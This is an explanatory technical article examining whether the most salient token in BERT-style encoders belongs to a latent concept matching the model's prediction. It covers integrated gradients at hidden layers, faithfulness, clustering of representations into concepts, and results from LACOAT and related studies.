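# Does the most salient token in a BERT-style encoder carry the concept behind the prediction?

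## Encoders, salient tokens, latent concepts and faithfulness

A text classifier is a program that gives a text a label, such as positive or negative for a film review. Many classifiers use an encoder, a neural network that reads the whole text at once and turns each piece of it into a long list of numbers. Those numbers determine the label but don't directly show why it was chosen. Attribution methods try to explain the label by scoring every word for how much it contributed. These scores may be wrong, and researchers have several ways to check them. One is to take the encoder's numbers for the highest-scoring word, find the training examples with similar numbers, and see whether those examples go with the predicted label. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, ran this check on three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R) and on Llama 2, a model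 that generates text.

According to *UltraBERT* (2026), encoders have developed more slowly than text-generating models since BERT appeared in 2018. *NeoMME* (2026) lists ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT among the newer encoders. It also cites Ettin, a comparison of encoders and text-generating models with the same shape, data order and training recipe. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, while the text-generating models did better at writing.

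### From a sentence to a label

In *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. An imaginary film review might contain the sentence "The film captures the grief of a small town." If the vocabulary holds all nine words whole, the sentence gives ten tokens, counting the full stop. BERT then adds a classification token at the front, which stands for no word, and a separator at the end.

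Each token is first represented as a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. This initial vector depends only on the token, its position and the input segment it belongs to. Twelve successive layers then update the vectors. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw information from all the others, both before and after it. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden representation. The review sentence has twelve tokens and thirteen layers, counting the input as layer 0, so it has 156 hidden representations.

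"Captures" is the third word in both the review and the sentence "The army captures the town by night", so its two vectors are identical at layer 0. From layer 1 on they can differ, because one contains information from "film" and the other from "army". By the upper layers, the vector at that position contains much information that did not come from "captures" itself.

BERT is trained in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict hidden words from the words around them. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia for this task. In fine-tuning, they continued training on labelled examples of one task and updated every parameter. RoBERTa has the same architecture but, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), it was trained for longer, on roughly ten times more data, and without BERT's second pre-training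 task, which was to predict whether one sentence follows another. XLM-R is a related multilingual model.

Fine-tuning adds very little to the network. For a task with two labels the new part is one weight vector per label, 1,536 numbers beside BERT's 110 million. Write *h* for the vector of the classification token at layer 12, and *w*₊ and *w*₋ for the two weight vectors. The scores of the labels are the dot products *s*₊ = *w*₊ · *h* and *s*₋ = *w*₋ · *h*, and the probability of "positive" is

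*P*(positive) = exp(*s*₊) / (exp(*s*₊) + exp(*s*₋)).

For instance, scores of 2 and −1 give the review a probability of about 95% of being positive. Pre-training does not make *h* a good summary of the sentence, and Devlin and colleagues warn that it is not a meaningful one until fine-tuning.

Only the classification token's vector enters this formula. The other eleven vectors of layer 12 do not affect the label, although vectors at the same positions in earlier layers fed into the classification token through attention.

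The other kind of output is one label per word. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, the program labels "film" as a noun and "captures" as a verb. The output layer predicts each word's label from that word's own last-layer vector. Yu and colleagues studied tagging with 44 possible tags and three tasks with one label per text: sentiment in film reviews, toxicity in online comments, and whether one sentence follows logically from another.

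### What a salient word leaves open

Suppose the classifier labels the review positive and a user asks why. An attribution method gives each token a saliency score. Yu and colleagues used integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one. Suppose "captures" gets the highest score.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a display of such scores as a claim that some parts of the input were more relevant to the model's decision than others. They also describe, without endorsing it, an underlying assumption that the parts contribute independently of each other. This assumption often fits language poorly. In "The film never captures the grief of a small town", the contribution of "captures" depends on "never", and a single score per word cannot show that dependence.

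Even a correct attribution score may not identify the concept behind a prediction. Yu and colleagues give the example of "trump", which can be a verb, a surname or part of the name of a tower. If an attribution method marks "trump" as salient, the user still cannot tell which of these the model was using. "Captures" is also ambiguous, though less so, since armies, cameras and films can all capture things.

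A user who reads the sentence can tell which sense of a salient word the writer intended, but not how the model has grouped that word with others, and the two may differ. *NxPlain* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "immigrant". One model may group it with "resident" and "non-immigrant", as a word for a person's status, while another groups it with "alien" and "illegal", as hate speech does. The word could be salient for both models in the same sentence, but only the second grouping is a cause for concern. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about programming code, where "<" may compare two numbers, open a type parameter or begin a PHP tag.

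The proposed remedy is to look at which other hidden representations lie near a given one. The method runs the training texts through the model, collects the vectors at one layer, and groups those that lie close together with a clustering algorithm. Each cluster is a latent concept, "latent" meaning that no one defined it beforehand. A concept may turn out to be a set of verbs of praise, a set of surnames or merely a set of words with a hyphen. To explain the prediction for the review, the method finds the concept to which the vector of "captures" belongs and shows its other members.

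NxPlain, a web tool that Dalvi and colleagues presented in May 2023, already worked this way. They saw a gap in each of two lines of research. One studied what knowledge a network's vectors contain, but did not show that the network used it. The other identified the words a prediction depended on, but went no further than the words. NxPlain combined the two by using integrated gradients to pick the salient words and then looking up their latent concepts. In the demonstration, "captures" was the most salient word of a sentence in a sentiment task, and the tool linked it to a concept of positive verbs.

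That is a satisfying explanation. Whether it is a true one is a separate matter.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people.

The review shows how an explanation's plausibility and faithfulness can differ. A classifier might learn to depend on "town" because its training reviews mentioned small towns mostly when the critic liked the film. It would then still answer "positive" if someone replaced "captures" with "mangles". An explanation that marks "captures" would seem right to almost every reader, but it would be false. One that marks "town" would look absurd, but it would correctly identify the word the classifier used, so it would be more useful for finding the fault.

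Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People who use it will do better at their task, because they will trust the model when the highlighting looks sensible and distrust it otherwise. But the highlighting is designed to have nothing to do with how the model decides, so an explanation's usefulness does not show that it is faithful. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that situation.

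They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing faithfulness, because it measures plausibility. The task's correct answers should play no part either, because they only show what the model should have done, and a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. They also think it is pointless to demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so someone will always find an input on which it fails. They ask instead for a measure of how faithful a method is for a particular model and a particular task or kind of input.

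Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, have since turned the idea into two conditions: the scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and the model's training must have prepared it for that intervention. The second condition is easy to overlook. For example, one could test the score of "captures" by replacing the word with BERT's mask token and measuring the change in the probability of "positive". But the mask token appears only in pre-training, not in fine-tuning, as Devlin and colleagues point out. A drop in the probability might therefore come from the loss of the verb or from the unfamiliar input, and the drop alone does not show which.

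### The question and its origin

Yu and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on NxPlain, published Latent Concept Attribution (LACOAT) in 2024. The method forms latent concepts from the training data at every layer, picks the most salient hidden representations of a new sentence, and assigns each to a concept. In the last module, PlausiFyer, ChatGPT describes what the sentence and the concept have in common. Yu and colleagues left the model's predicted label out of the prompt because, when it was included, ChatGPT explained how the sentence, concept and label were related whether or not the label was correct.

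The step that picks the salient representations needed its own test, but nobody knows which representations are truly salient, so there were no correct answers to check against. Yu and colleagues instead reasoned from what a well-trained model should look like. Fine-tuning pushes the last layers to separate the labels, so each latent concept there should consist mostly of material that goes with one label. If that holds and the attribution method works, the representation it ranks highest should belong to a concept that goes with the predicted label. They phrased the question as whether the salient representation "correctly represents the latent space of the output".

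The answer takes the form of a count. For each of *N* examples, let *rᵢ* be the selected representation, *C*(*rᵢ*) the latent concept that contains it and *ŷᵢ* the label that the model predicted. Then

agreement rate = (number of examples in which the label of *C*(*rᵢ*) equals *ŷᵢ*) / *N*.

A concept has a label only if more than 90% of its members have that label or come from sentences that have it. All other concepts are mixed and never match.

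Suppose the most salient vector is that of "captures", which belongs to a concept with "evokes" and "conveys", and 95% of the concept's members come from positive reviews. The prediction was positive, so the example counts as a match. If the share were 70%, the concept would be mixed and the example would count as a miss, even if the verb had driven the prediction. If the most salient vector is instead that of the classification token, its neighbours are probably the classification tokens of other reviews, and the example is checked by whether those reviews were positive. In tagging, Yu and colleagues expected the word being tagged to be grouped with words that have the same tag, such as "captures" with other verbs.

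The design has several advantages by Jacovi and Goldberg's standards. Its result is graded rather than yes-or-no, it doesn't require anyone to judge whether an explanation looks good, and it compares the concept with the label the model predicted, whether or not that label is correct. It still relies on human labels to name the concepts, because the names are based on the annotation of the training data. A larger difficulty is that a vector's membership in a group reflects where the vector lies. Madsen and colleagues stress, about a related technique, that a network's vectors can contain information the network doesn't use for its prediction. Whether this objection applies to the check depends on which vector it selects, and at which layer.

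Later work builds on both tools. Sharma and colleagues (2025) map salient tokens to latent concepts in models of programming code. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, also start from the most salient token of a film review, but then remove its concept from the sentence's representation and measure the damage. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, use LACOAT as a baseline for a method that forms the concepts with less computation.

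## How saliency is computed at each layer

The agreement check on "The film captures the grief of a small town" requires selecting one of the sentence's hidden representations. LACOAT selects it by a gradient-based saliency score. Researchers developed the saliency formulas for a network's input, but the formulas also work at any layer above it. At the last layer, saliency is concentrated on one vector because that vector is the classifier's only input.

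### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one number changes slightly and all the others stay the same. Let *F* be the output, such as the probability of "positive", and let *xᵢₖ* be the *k*-th number in the embedding of token *i*, meaning its vector at layer 0. Each token in BERT has 768 gradients ∂*F*/∂*xᵢₖ*, and a saliency method must combine them into one score. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, describe a simple way to do this, which is to average their absolute values:

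gradient score of token *i* = (1/768) Σₖ |∂*F*/∂*xᵢₖ*|.

This gives the output's sensitivity to the token but not the direction of the effect, so a word that counts against "positive" can score as high as one that counts for it. Gradient-times-input keeps the sign:

gradient-times-input score of token *i* = Σₖ *xᵢₖ* · ∂*F*/∂*xᵢₖ*.

In a linear model, the gradient is the coefficient, so multiplying each input by its gradient gives the amount that term adds to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call this a reasonable starting point for deep networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, but they show how it can fail. For example, a function of one number *x* might rise from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stay at 1. At *x* = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient and gradient-times-input are both 0, even though only *x* could have raised the output.

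Gradients are also small when a classifier is confident, even if the words had a large effect on its prediction. When the classifier gives the review about a 95% probability of being positive, raising the "positive" score slightly increases that probability at a rate of only 0.045, compared with 0.25 when both scores are 0.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to collect gradients all the way from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline *x*′ represents the absence of any signal. For an image it can be a black picture, and for a text they recommend replacing every embedding with zeros. The method moves from *x*′ to *x* in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance covered:

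IG(*i*) = Σₖ (*xᵢₖ* − *x*′*ᵢₖ*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢₖ* dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example of the function that goes flat, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

In practice a program computes the gradient at evenly spaced points and averages the results. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the answer within 5% of the true value, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Anyone can check whether the number was high enough, because the exact scores satisfy a rule called completeness:

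Σᵢ IG(*i*) = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′).

The scores must add up to the difference between the model's output at the actual input and its output at the baseline. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes each score as a portion of this difference.

Another rule, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b), matters even more for the agreement check. If the output does not depend on a variable, that variable scores exactly zero. This follows from the formula because the gradient for such a variable is zero at every point on the path, so the integral is zero too. Plain gradients and gradient-times-input also obey the rule.

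The straight path is a choice, and a different path can divide the same total differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). On the straight path the first number is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients give it the whole score of 1. Changing the numbers from baseline to input one at a time, and averaging over both orders, gives each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective, but they prove that the straight path is the only single path that always treats interchangeable variables alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still depends on assumptions.

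Sundararajan and colleagues relied on such rules because every experiment they could think of failed to separate the attribution method's faults from those of the model or the altered data. The agreement check is an attempt at such an experiment.

### Applying the formula to a hidden layer

The upper part of a network is itself a function. Write *F*ₗ for everything above layer *l*: it takes the hidden representations of that layer as its input and returns the same output as before. If *hᵢₖ* is the *k*-th number in token *i*'s vector at layer *l*, the score becomes

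IGₗ(*i*) = Σₖ (*hᵢₖ* − *h*′*ᵢₖ*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*F*ₗ(*h*′ + α(*h* − *h*′))/∂*hᵢₖ* dα.

Only the starting point of the calculation changes. Completeness and the zero rule still hold, but they apply to the vectors at layer *l*. A high score for "captures" at layer 8 means that the vector at the third word's position contributed a lot. That vector also holds information from other words, so the score can't be attributed to "captures" alone.

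Sundararajan and colleagues justify an all-zero baseline for text by observing that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero vector can stand for a word with no importance. They concede that no real text has all-zero embeddings. Their reason does not carry over well to BERT's hidden layers. At the end of every layer, BERT rescales each vector so that its 768 numbers have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then applies a learned multiplier and offset to each number. Before the multiplier and offset are applied, every vector has the same length, about 27.7, whether it belongs to "captures" or to "of". An unimportant word's vector therefore cannot simply shrink towards zero, and a zero vector is far from any input the upper layers received in training.

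The path from zero passes through other unfamiliar states. Attention weights depend on dot products between transformed copies of the vectors. When every vector is a tenth of its normal length, those products shrink to roughly a hundredth, ignoring constant terms, and the weights become nearly equal. Gradients early in the path therefore come from a network where each position draws almost evenly on all the others. They count as much towards the score as gradients near the real sentence.

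An all-zero baseline is easier to defend at the last layer, where it gives both labels a score of 0 and a probability of 50%. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024), a study of encoders that rank search results, also calls for a baseline at which the prediction is neutral. At lower layers, the constant terms in the layers above can push the output for an all-zero input towards one label. The scores at each layer add up to *F*ₗ(*h*) − *F*ₗ(*h*′), and this total then differs from layer to layer. A score of 0.2 at layer 3 may therefore not mean the same as 0.2 at layer 9, though the ranking within each layer is still usable.

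A researcher can avoid zero hidden vectors by interpolating between inputs instead of hidden states. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden unit as the flow of attribution through it. The unit's activation *y* changes as the embeddings move from the baseline to the real text, and its score is the integral of (∂*F*/∂*y*) · (∂*y*/∂α) over α, the position along that path. The hidden layer's baseline is whatever the network computes from the baseline input, and the layer's path is usually curved. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that conductance is equivalent to integrated gradients along such a path, and gives a faster way to compute it.

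### LACOAT's settings

Yu and colleagues computed saliency with integrated gradients, using a zero vector as the baseline and 500 steps, which is more than usually recommended. They chose integrated gradients because it was well established, and say that any other method that finds salient representations could replace it.

Their concepts consist of whole words, but their tokenizers split some words into pieces, so they averaged both the vectors and the attribution scores over each word's pieces. Averaging the scores, unlike adding them, can rank a word below another that contributed less. Suppose a rare adjective splits into three pieces that score 0.3 each, and an ordinary word in one piece scores 0.4. The adjective contributed 0.9 in total, but its average is 0.3, so it ranks below the ordinary word. The averaged scores also no longer add up to the change in the output.

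To build an explanation, LACOAT keeps the highest-scoring tokens that together make up 50% of the total attribution. If four tokens score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the total is 2.0 and the top token accounts for only 45%, so LACOAT keeps the top two. If some scores are negative, a token can account for more than 100% of the total. Taking absolute values first avoids this, and Mohebbi and colleagues did so when ranking tokens in one experiment. The agreement check does not need the 50% rule because it uses only the most salient representation.

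### Why only one vector can score at the last layer

A sentiment classifier computes its label scores only from *h*, the classification token's vector at layer 12. Replacing the layer-12 vector of "captures" with any other word's vector, or with random numbers, would not change the probability of "positive".

The output depends only on the classification token's last-layer vector, so every other token, including "captures", has a score of exactly zero at that layer. By completeness, the scores must add up to the full change in the output, so the classification token's score equals that change. For the review, that is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45 if the output is a probability.

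The other tokens get zero saliency for every text, whether the encoder's weights are trained or random. The choice of baseline and path doesn't matter, because the gradient for these tokens is zero everywhere. Adding layers between *h* and the label scores doesn't change the result either, as long as those layers take only *h* as input.

A small example shows how the scores change one layer down. Let each representation be a single number. The text contains the word "good", and the output is 3*h*, where *h* is the classification token's last-layer value. Attention and the rest of the last layer compute that value as

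*h* = 0.25*a* + 0.75*b*,

where *a* = 0.2 is the classification token's value one layer down and *b* = 1.0 is the value of "good" there. So *h* = 0.05 + 0.75 = 0.8, and the output is 2.4. The baseline is zero, and because the function is linear, integrated gradients reduce to the gradient times the value.

| Layer | Representation | Value | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Classification token | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 |
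| Last | "good" | Any | 0 | 0 |
| One below | Classification token | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| One below | "good" | 1.0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The scores add up to 2.4 at both layers, as completeness requires, but "good" has a score of zero at the last layer and almost 94% of the total one layer below. By the last layer, the word's contribution had already reached the classification token, and whatever the network still stored at the word's own position no longer affected the prediction. A score of zero at the last layer therefore doesn't show how important the word is in the text.

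In a real encoder, the weights 0.25 and 0.75 would depend on *a* and *b*, so the function would be nonlinear and would require the integral, but the value at the last layer would still be zero.

Yu and colleagues observed the same pattern. When they asked people to compare LACOAT with ordinary integrated gradients, they showed the integrated-gradient scores for layer 0 because at layer 12 the method had marked only the classification token. They thought this would look implausible and might lower the method's ratings.

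When the model tags a word such as "captures", that word's last-layer vector gets the entire score, and every other token, including the classification token, gets zero. If the word is split into pieces and the output layer uses only the first, averaging over the pieces lowers the word's score, but it is still the highest because all the others are zero.

Which tokens can receive a non-zero score depends on which vectors the classifier reads. Mohebbi and colleagues trained a separate small classifier at each layer of BERT, without fine-tuning BERT itself, on the average of all token vectors except the classification token and padding. They scored each token by multiplying its vector by the gradient with respect to that average, so every token in the average can score, even at layer 12. The separator and the full stop contributed most in the upper layers when the task was to estimate sentence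 length. Verb endings such as "-ed" and "-s" scored highly when the task was to tell present from past tense. The single non-zero score in Yu and colleagues' sentiment models therefore comes from the position their classifiers read, not from a general property of last-layer vectors.

Explaining a raw label score instead of a probability, as some researchers do, could disturb the ranking. If both label scores are negative, say −1 and −2, the model predicts the label with −1, and with a zero baseline the classification token's score is also −1. A ranking by signed scores would then place every token that scores zero above it. Ranking by absolute value avoids this. So does explaining the probability, because in a two-label classifier without constant terms, the predicted label's probability is above the baseline's 50%, which makes the classification token's score positive.

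### The saliency rule and the position rule

There are two ways to select the representation for the agreement check. The saliency rule takes the representation with the highest saliency score at layer *l*. The position rule uses no scores and takes the representation at the position the classifier reads, which is the classification token for sentiment and the tagged word for tagging. For a model that fills in a masked word, it would be the mask token. Llama 2 has no classification token, so Yu and colleagues used the last token of the prompt instead.

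The first version of the LACOAT paper compared the two rules. At the last layer they select the same vector, except in the occasional case of negative label scores, so their agreement rates there should be the same. The comparison can distinguish the rules only at lower layers. In the example with "good", the saliency rule selects "good" one layer below the top, while the position rule still selects the classification token, with its 0.15.

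The position rule and the saliency rule differ most clearly at layer 0, where the vectors don't yet contain any context. The classification token always comes first, so its vector at this layer is the same for every review. The position rule always selects that vector, so it can't distinguish praise from complaint. The saliency rule can select "captures" or "grief", whose embeddings at least differ from those of other words.

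Garg and colleagues instead trace the raw score of the predicted label back to the initial embeddings and select the token that contributed most. They then take that token's vector at a higher layer, such as layer 8. This keeps the choice tied to a word in the text, but the score belongs to the token's initial embedding, not to the vector they use. In the small example, "good" would probably still have the highest score at the embeddings, but its vector at the last layer would be a number with no effect on the output.

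## How latent concepts are found, labelled and matched

After the saliency or position rule selects a vector, the agreement check requires a set of labelled latent concepts from the same layer. Most of the finding and labelling happens before anyone explains a prediction. Yu and colleagues clustered each layer separately, and their choices about sampling, the number of clusters and the labelling threshold affect how many examples can match.

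### Choosing the vectors

The sentiment data contained 13,878 training texts, and clustering every word in them would have taken too much memory. Yu and colleagues therefore dropped words that occurred fewer than five times and took 20 random occurrences of each remaining word, assuming that a word has at most 20 distinct uses. But they kept the classification token's vector from every text.

If "captures" occurs 60 times in the reviews and "film" 5,000 times, each contributes 20 vectors. The classification token contributes 13,878, as many as about 700 ordinary words. A concept can consist of words, classification tokens or both.

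### Merging them into groups

The clustering is agglomerative, meaning that every vector starts as its own group and the algorithm repeatedly merges two groups into one. Ward's criterion determines which two. It picks the pair whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and the mean of their group. For groups *A* and *B* with |*A*| and |*B*| members and means *m*_A and *m*_B, the added amount is

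cost(*A*, *B*) = |*A*||*B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|) · ‖*m*_A − *m*_B‖².

Suppose each vector is a single number, with "captures" at 0, "evokes" at 1, "drags" at 5 and "bores" at 7. The algorithm first merges "captures" and "evokes", because this gives the smallest increase in the within-group sum of squares, ½ · 1² = 0.5. It then merges "drags" and "bores", which adds ½ · 2² = 2. Merging the two pairs would add 1 · 5.5² = 30.25. If the researcher has asked for two groups, the algorithm stops before that step, leaving one group of praise and one of complaint.

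Ward's criterion merges the two groups that least increase the total squared distance between vectors and their group means, and this increase depends on the groups' sizes as well as the distance between them. Adding one vector to a group of 100 whose mean is 1 away increases the total by about 0.99, but merging two groups of 100 whose means are 1 apart increases it by 50. Ward's criterion therefore tends to keep large groups separate even when they are close together, so a crowded region, such as one filled with thousands of classification tokens, can end up as many concepts.

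The researcher sets the number of groups in advance. Yu and colleagues used 400 for sentiment and for natural language inference, and 600 for tagging and toxicity. The procedure comes from *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022). In that paper, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues clustered BERT's vectors, before any fine-tuning, for about 210,000 words of news text. They chose 1,000 groups to avoid both very large groups and groups with fewer than five different words. The elbow and silhouette methods, two standard ways to choose the number, gave unreliable results. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) also applies agglomerative clustering to BERT's vectors, but stops merging at a distance threshold, so the number of groups depends on the data.

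Dalvi and colleagues showed annotators 279 groups from BERT's last layer, and the annotators judged 87.1% of them meaningful. However, people are good at finding a connection between the words in a list. Some of the distinctions between groups were finer than those in a grammar book. For instance, decimal numbers used as percentages were in one group and those used for sums of money were in another.

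### The 90% rule

Dalvi and colleagues also compared the groups with existing categories, counting a match if 90% of a group's words belonged to the category. At the last layer, 30% of the groups matched a part-of-speech tag. When they merged the tags into nine broad ones, 50% of the same groups matched. The share of groups that get a label therefore depends partly on how specific the labels are.

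Yu and colleagues applied a similar threshold to the classes of each task, but required a share above 90%. Each word takes the label of the review it appears in, so "town" counts as positive in a positive review.

If a concept consists of 20 vectors of "captures" and 18 come from positive reviews, the concept is mixed, because the share must exceed 90% and 18 is exactly 90%. With 19, the concept is positive. Small groups are more likely to pass this threshold by chance. If half of all texts are positive, five randomly chosen members will all be positive about once in 32 tries, whereas 19 or more of 20 will be positive only about once in 50,000. Unbalanced training data also makes the threshold easier to pass. If 85% of the texts had one label, a group unrelated to the task would already be close to 90%.

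In tagging, the rule gave a tag to 87% of BERT's last-layer concepts, 83% of RoBERTa's and 86% of XLM-R's. Many of the mixed concepts, which do not follow the task's labels, still made sense. One combined country names with their adjectives, such as "Sweden" and "Swedish", which have different tags but closely related meanings.

### How fine-tuning changes the layers

The agreement check assumes that fine-tuning organises the upper layers by label. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) provide the main evidence in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*. They clustered the same texts with BERT, XLM-R and ALBERT before and after fine-tuning. ALBERT is a smaller relative of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. They formed 600 groups per layer and required a 95% match. The patterns stayed the same when they varied the number of groups for BERT from 200 to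 1,000.

After fine-tuning, the lower layers kept many of their original concepts, but the overlap shrank with each higher layer and disappeared near the top. Before fine-tuning, at most 23% of the groups in BERT's final layers matched a part of speech. The share was below 5% after fine-tuning on sentiment and about 84% after fine-tuning on tagging. This suggests that fine-tuning reorganised the upper layers around the task rather than just removing grammatical information.

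Before fine-tuning on sentiment, Durrani and colleagues found only neutral groups of words at every layer. Afterwards, the final layers contained groups whose words came almost entirely from positive or from negative sentences. In ALBERT, such groups appeared from layer 3. A hate-speech task gave similar results, but none of the three models formed groups that matched the labels for natural language inference. Durrani and colleagues suggested that single words often indicate sentiment or hate speech, while inference depends on how two sentences relate.

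They also added a word from a labelled group to the front of a sentence and ran the classifier again to see whether the prediction changed. With the five most effective groups for each label at layer 12, this changed 43.4% of BERT's positive predictions to negative and 44.7% of its negative predictions to positive. These words influence the classifier, but the test changes the input text, so it doesn't show that the group itself, as a region of vectors at layer 12, plays any part in the prediction.

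### How many concepts go with a label

Yu and colleagues counted the class-labelled concepts at every layer. The table gives these counts, each out of 400, for sentiment and for MNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which the second sentence of each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

| Layer | Sentiment: BERT | Sentiment: RoBERTa | Sentiment: XLM-R | MNLI: BERT | MNLI: RoBERTa | MNLI: XLM-R |
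|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 45 | 55 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 57 | 46 | 60 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 49 | 141 | 71 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| 9 | 70 | 352 | 89 | 1 | 89 | 16 |
| 10 | 156 | 375 | 349 | 0 | 120 | 83 |
| 11 | 223 | 378 | 366 | 1 | 177 | 158 |
| 12 | 311 | 380 | 375 | 0 | 328 | 232 |

For sentiment, the number of labelled concepts stays roughly level through the lower layers and then rises quickly. RoBERTa's rise comes between layers 7 and 9, XLM-R's comes mostly at layer 10, and BERT's is more gradual. Toxicity follows the same pattern. Out of 600 concepts, BERT has 45 with a label at layer 0 and 529 at layer 12, while RoBERTa already has 455 at layer 7 and reaches 594 at the top layer.

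Almost all the labelled sentiment concepts in the early layers are negative, including 49 of 50 for BERT at layer 0 and all of them for RoBERTa and XLM-R. Layer-0 vectors contain no context, so these concepts can only reflect vocabulary. Perhaps critics have more words used only for bad films, or negative texts are more common in the data. A positive prediction therefore has almost no positive concepts to match at these layers, whichever vector the saliency rule selects. Durrani and colleagues, by contrast, found no labelled groups before fine-tuning, even at the lowest layer. They used different review data and a stricter threshold, and excluded groups with five or fewer different words, which would remove a group made up of one harsh adjective.

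The number of concepts with each label is a poor guide to how often the model predicts that label. On the same texts, XLM-R has 256 negative and 110 positive concepts at layer 11, but 105 negative and 270 positive at layer 12. Durrani and colleagues found no clear evidence of a connection between concept counts and predictions. BERT had mostly negative concepts in its last two layers and ALBERT had more positive ones, yet both labelled most of 37,000 random sentences negative (69.5% and 64.4%).

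BERT has no class-labelled concepts for MNLI at layer 12. Yu and colleagues suggested the task may be too complex for BERT to capture. But their BERT model classified 84% of MNLI examples correctly, nearly as many as XLM-R (84.5%), which has 232 labelled concepts.

A classifier can separate the labels even when clustering doesn't, because it needs only one direction in which the labels differ, while Ward's criterion uses distance in all 768 dimensions. Suppose two labels are 2 apart in one dimension, and each of the other 767 dimensions has a variance of 0.1 unrelated to the label. For two vectors with different labels, the label then adds 4 to the squared distance, and the other dimensions add about 153 on average. A classifier can tell the labels apart perfectly, but the clusters will mostly follow the other dimensions. A lack of class-labelled concepts is therefore poor evidence that a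 model has not learned the task.

The opposite error is also possible. Yu and colleagues clustered only the vector of the last prompt token for Llama 2, and 399 of the 400 concepts at layer 0 had a class label, compared with only 30 at layer 4. The layer 0 figure is probably an artefact. Llama 2's initial vectors do not contain position, so if every prompt ended with the same token, all 13,878 vectors were identical. An algorithm that must divide identical vectors into 400 groups may well produce 399 groups of one, which always pass the 90% rule, and one group containing the rest. The match rate at that layer was 2.88%, which supports this explanation because 399 is 2.88% of 13,878.

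### Matching a new sentence to a concept

Clustering assigns the training vectors to concepts but gives no rule for assigning new vectors. Dalvi and colleagues tried choosing the concept with the nearest mean, but found this inaccurate because the groups had irregular shapes. Agglomerative clustering also never undoes a merge, so a vector can end up closer to another group's mean than to its own group's.

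They got better results from logistic regression, which LACOAT also uses. The classifier works like BERT's output layer, except that it has one weight vector per concept instead of one per label. It learns from the training vectors and their concept numbers, and assigns a new vector to the most probable concept. When Dalvi and colleagues used the classifier to build a dataset, they discarded any match with a probability below 0.97. LACOAT has no such cut-off, so a word too rare to be in the clustering data still gets a concept.

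Yu and colleagues measured the accuracy of this step by training the classifier on 90% of the clustered vectors and testing it on the other 10%. For BERT on sentiment, accuracy was 100% at layer 0, 97.19% at layer 5, 90.42% at layer 9, 83.09% at layer 10 and 68.24% at layer 12. XLM-R's accuracy fell further, to 55.3% at layer 12. In tagging, BERT's accuracy at layer 12 was 84.19%.

The classifier scores perfectly at layer 0 because it only has to recognise the word. Two occurrences of "captures" have almost the same vector there, and most of the other sampled occurrences are in the training portion. In higher layers, context changes the vectors, and by the last layer they lie close together. Yu and colleagues attributed the drop in score to this crowding, citing earlier evidence that upper-layer vectors point in similar directions. Consistent with this, the correct concept was among the classifier's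 top two choices 83.24% of the time at layer 12 and among its top five 94.24% of the time. Random guessing among 400 concepts would put it in the top five 1.25% of the time.

The fixed number of groups may also contribute. RoBERTa's last layer has 254 negative concepts and 126 positive ones, but the model was trained only to separate negative text from positive, which doesn't require 254 kinds of negative text. Clustering with Ward's criterion must still produce 400 groups, so some boundaries may cut arbitrarily through a single dense region. No classifier could reliably place new vectors on the correct side of such a boundary.

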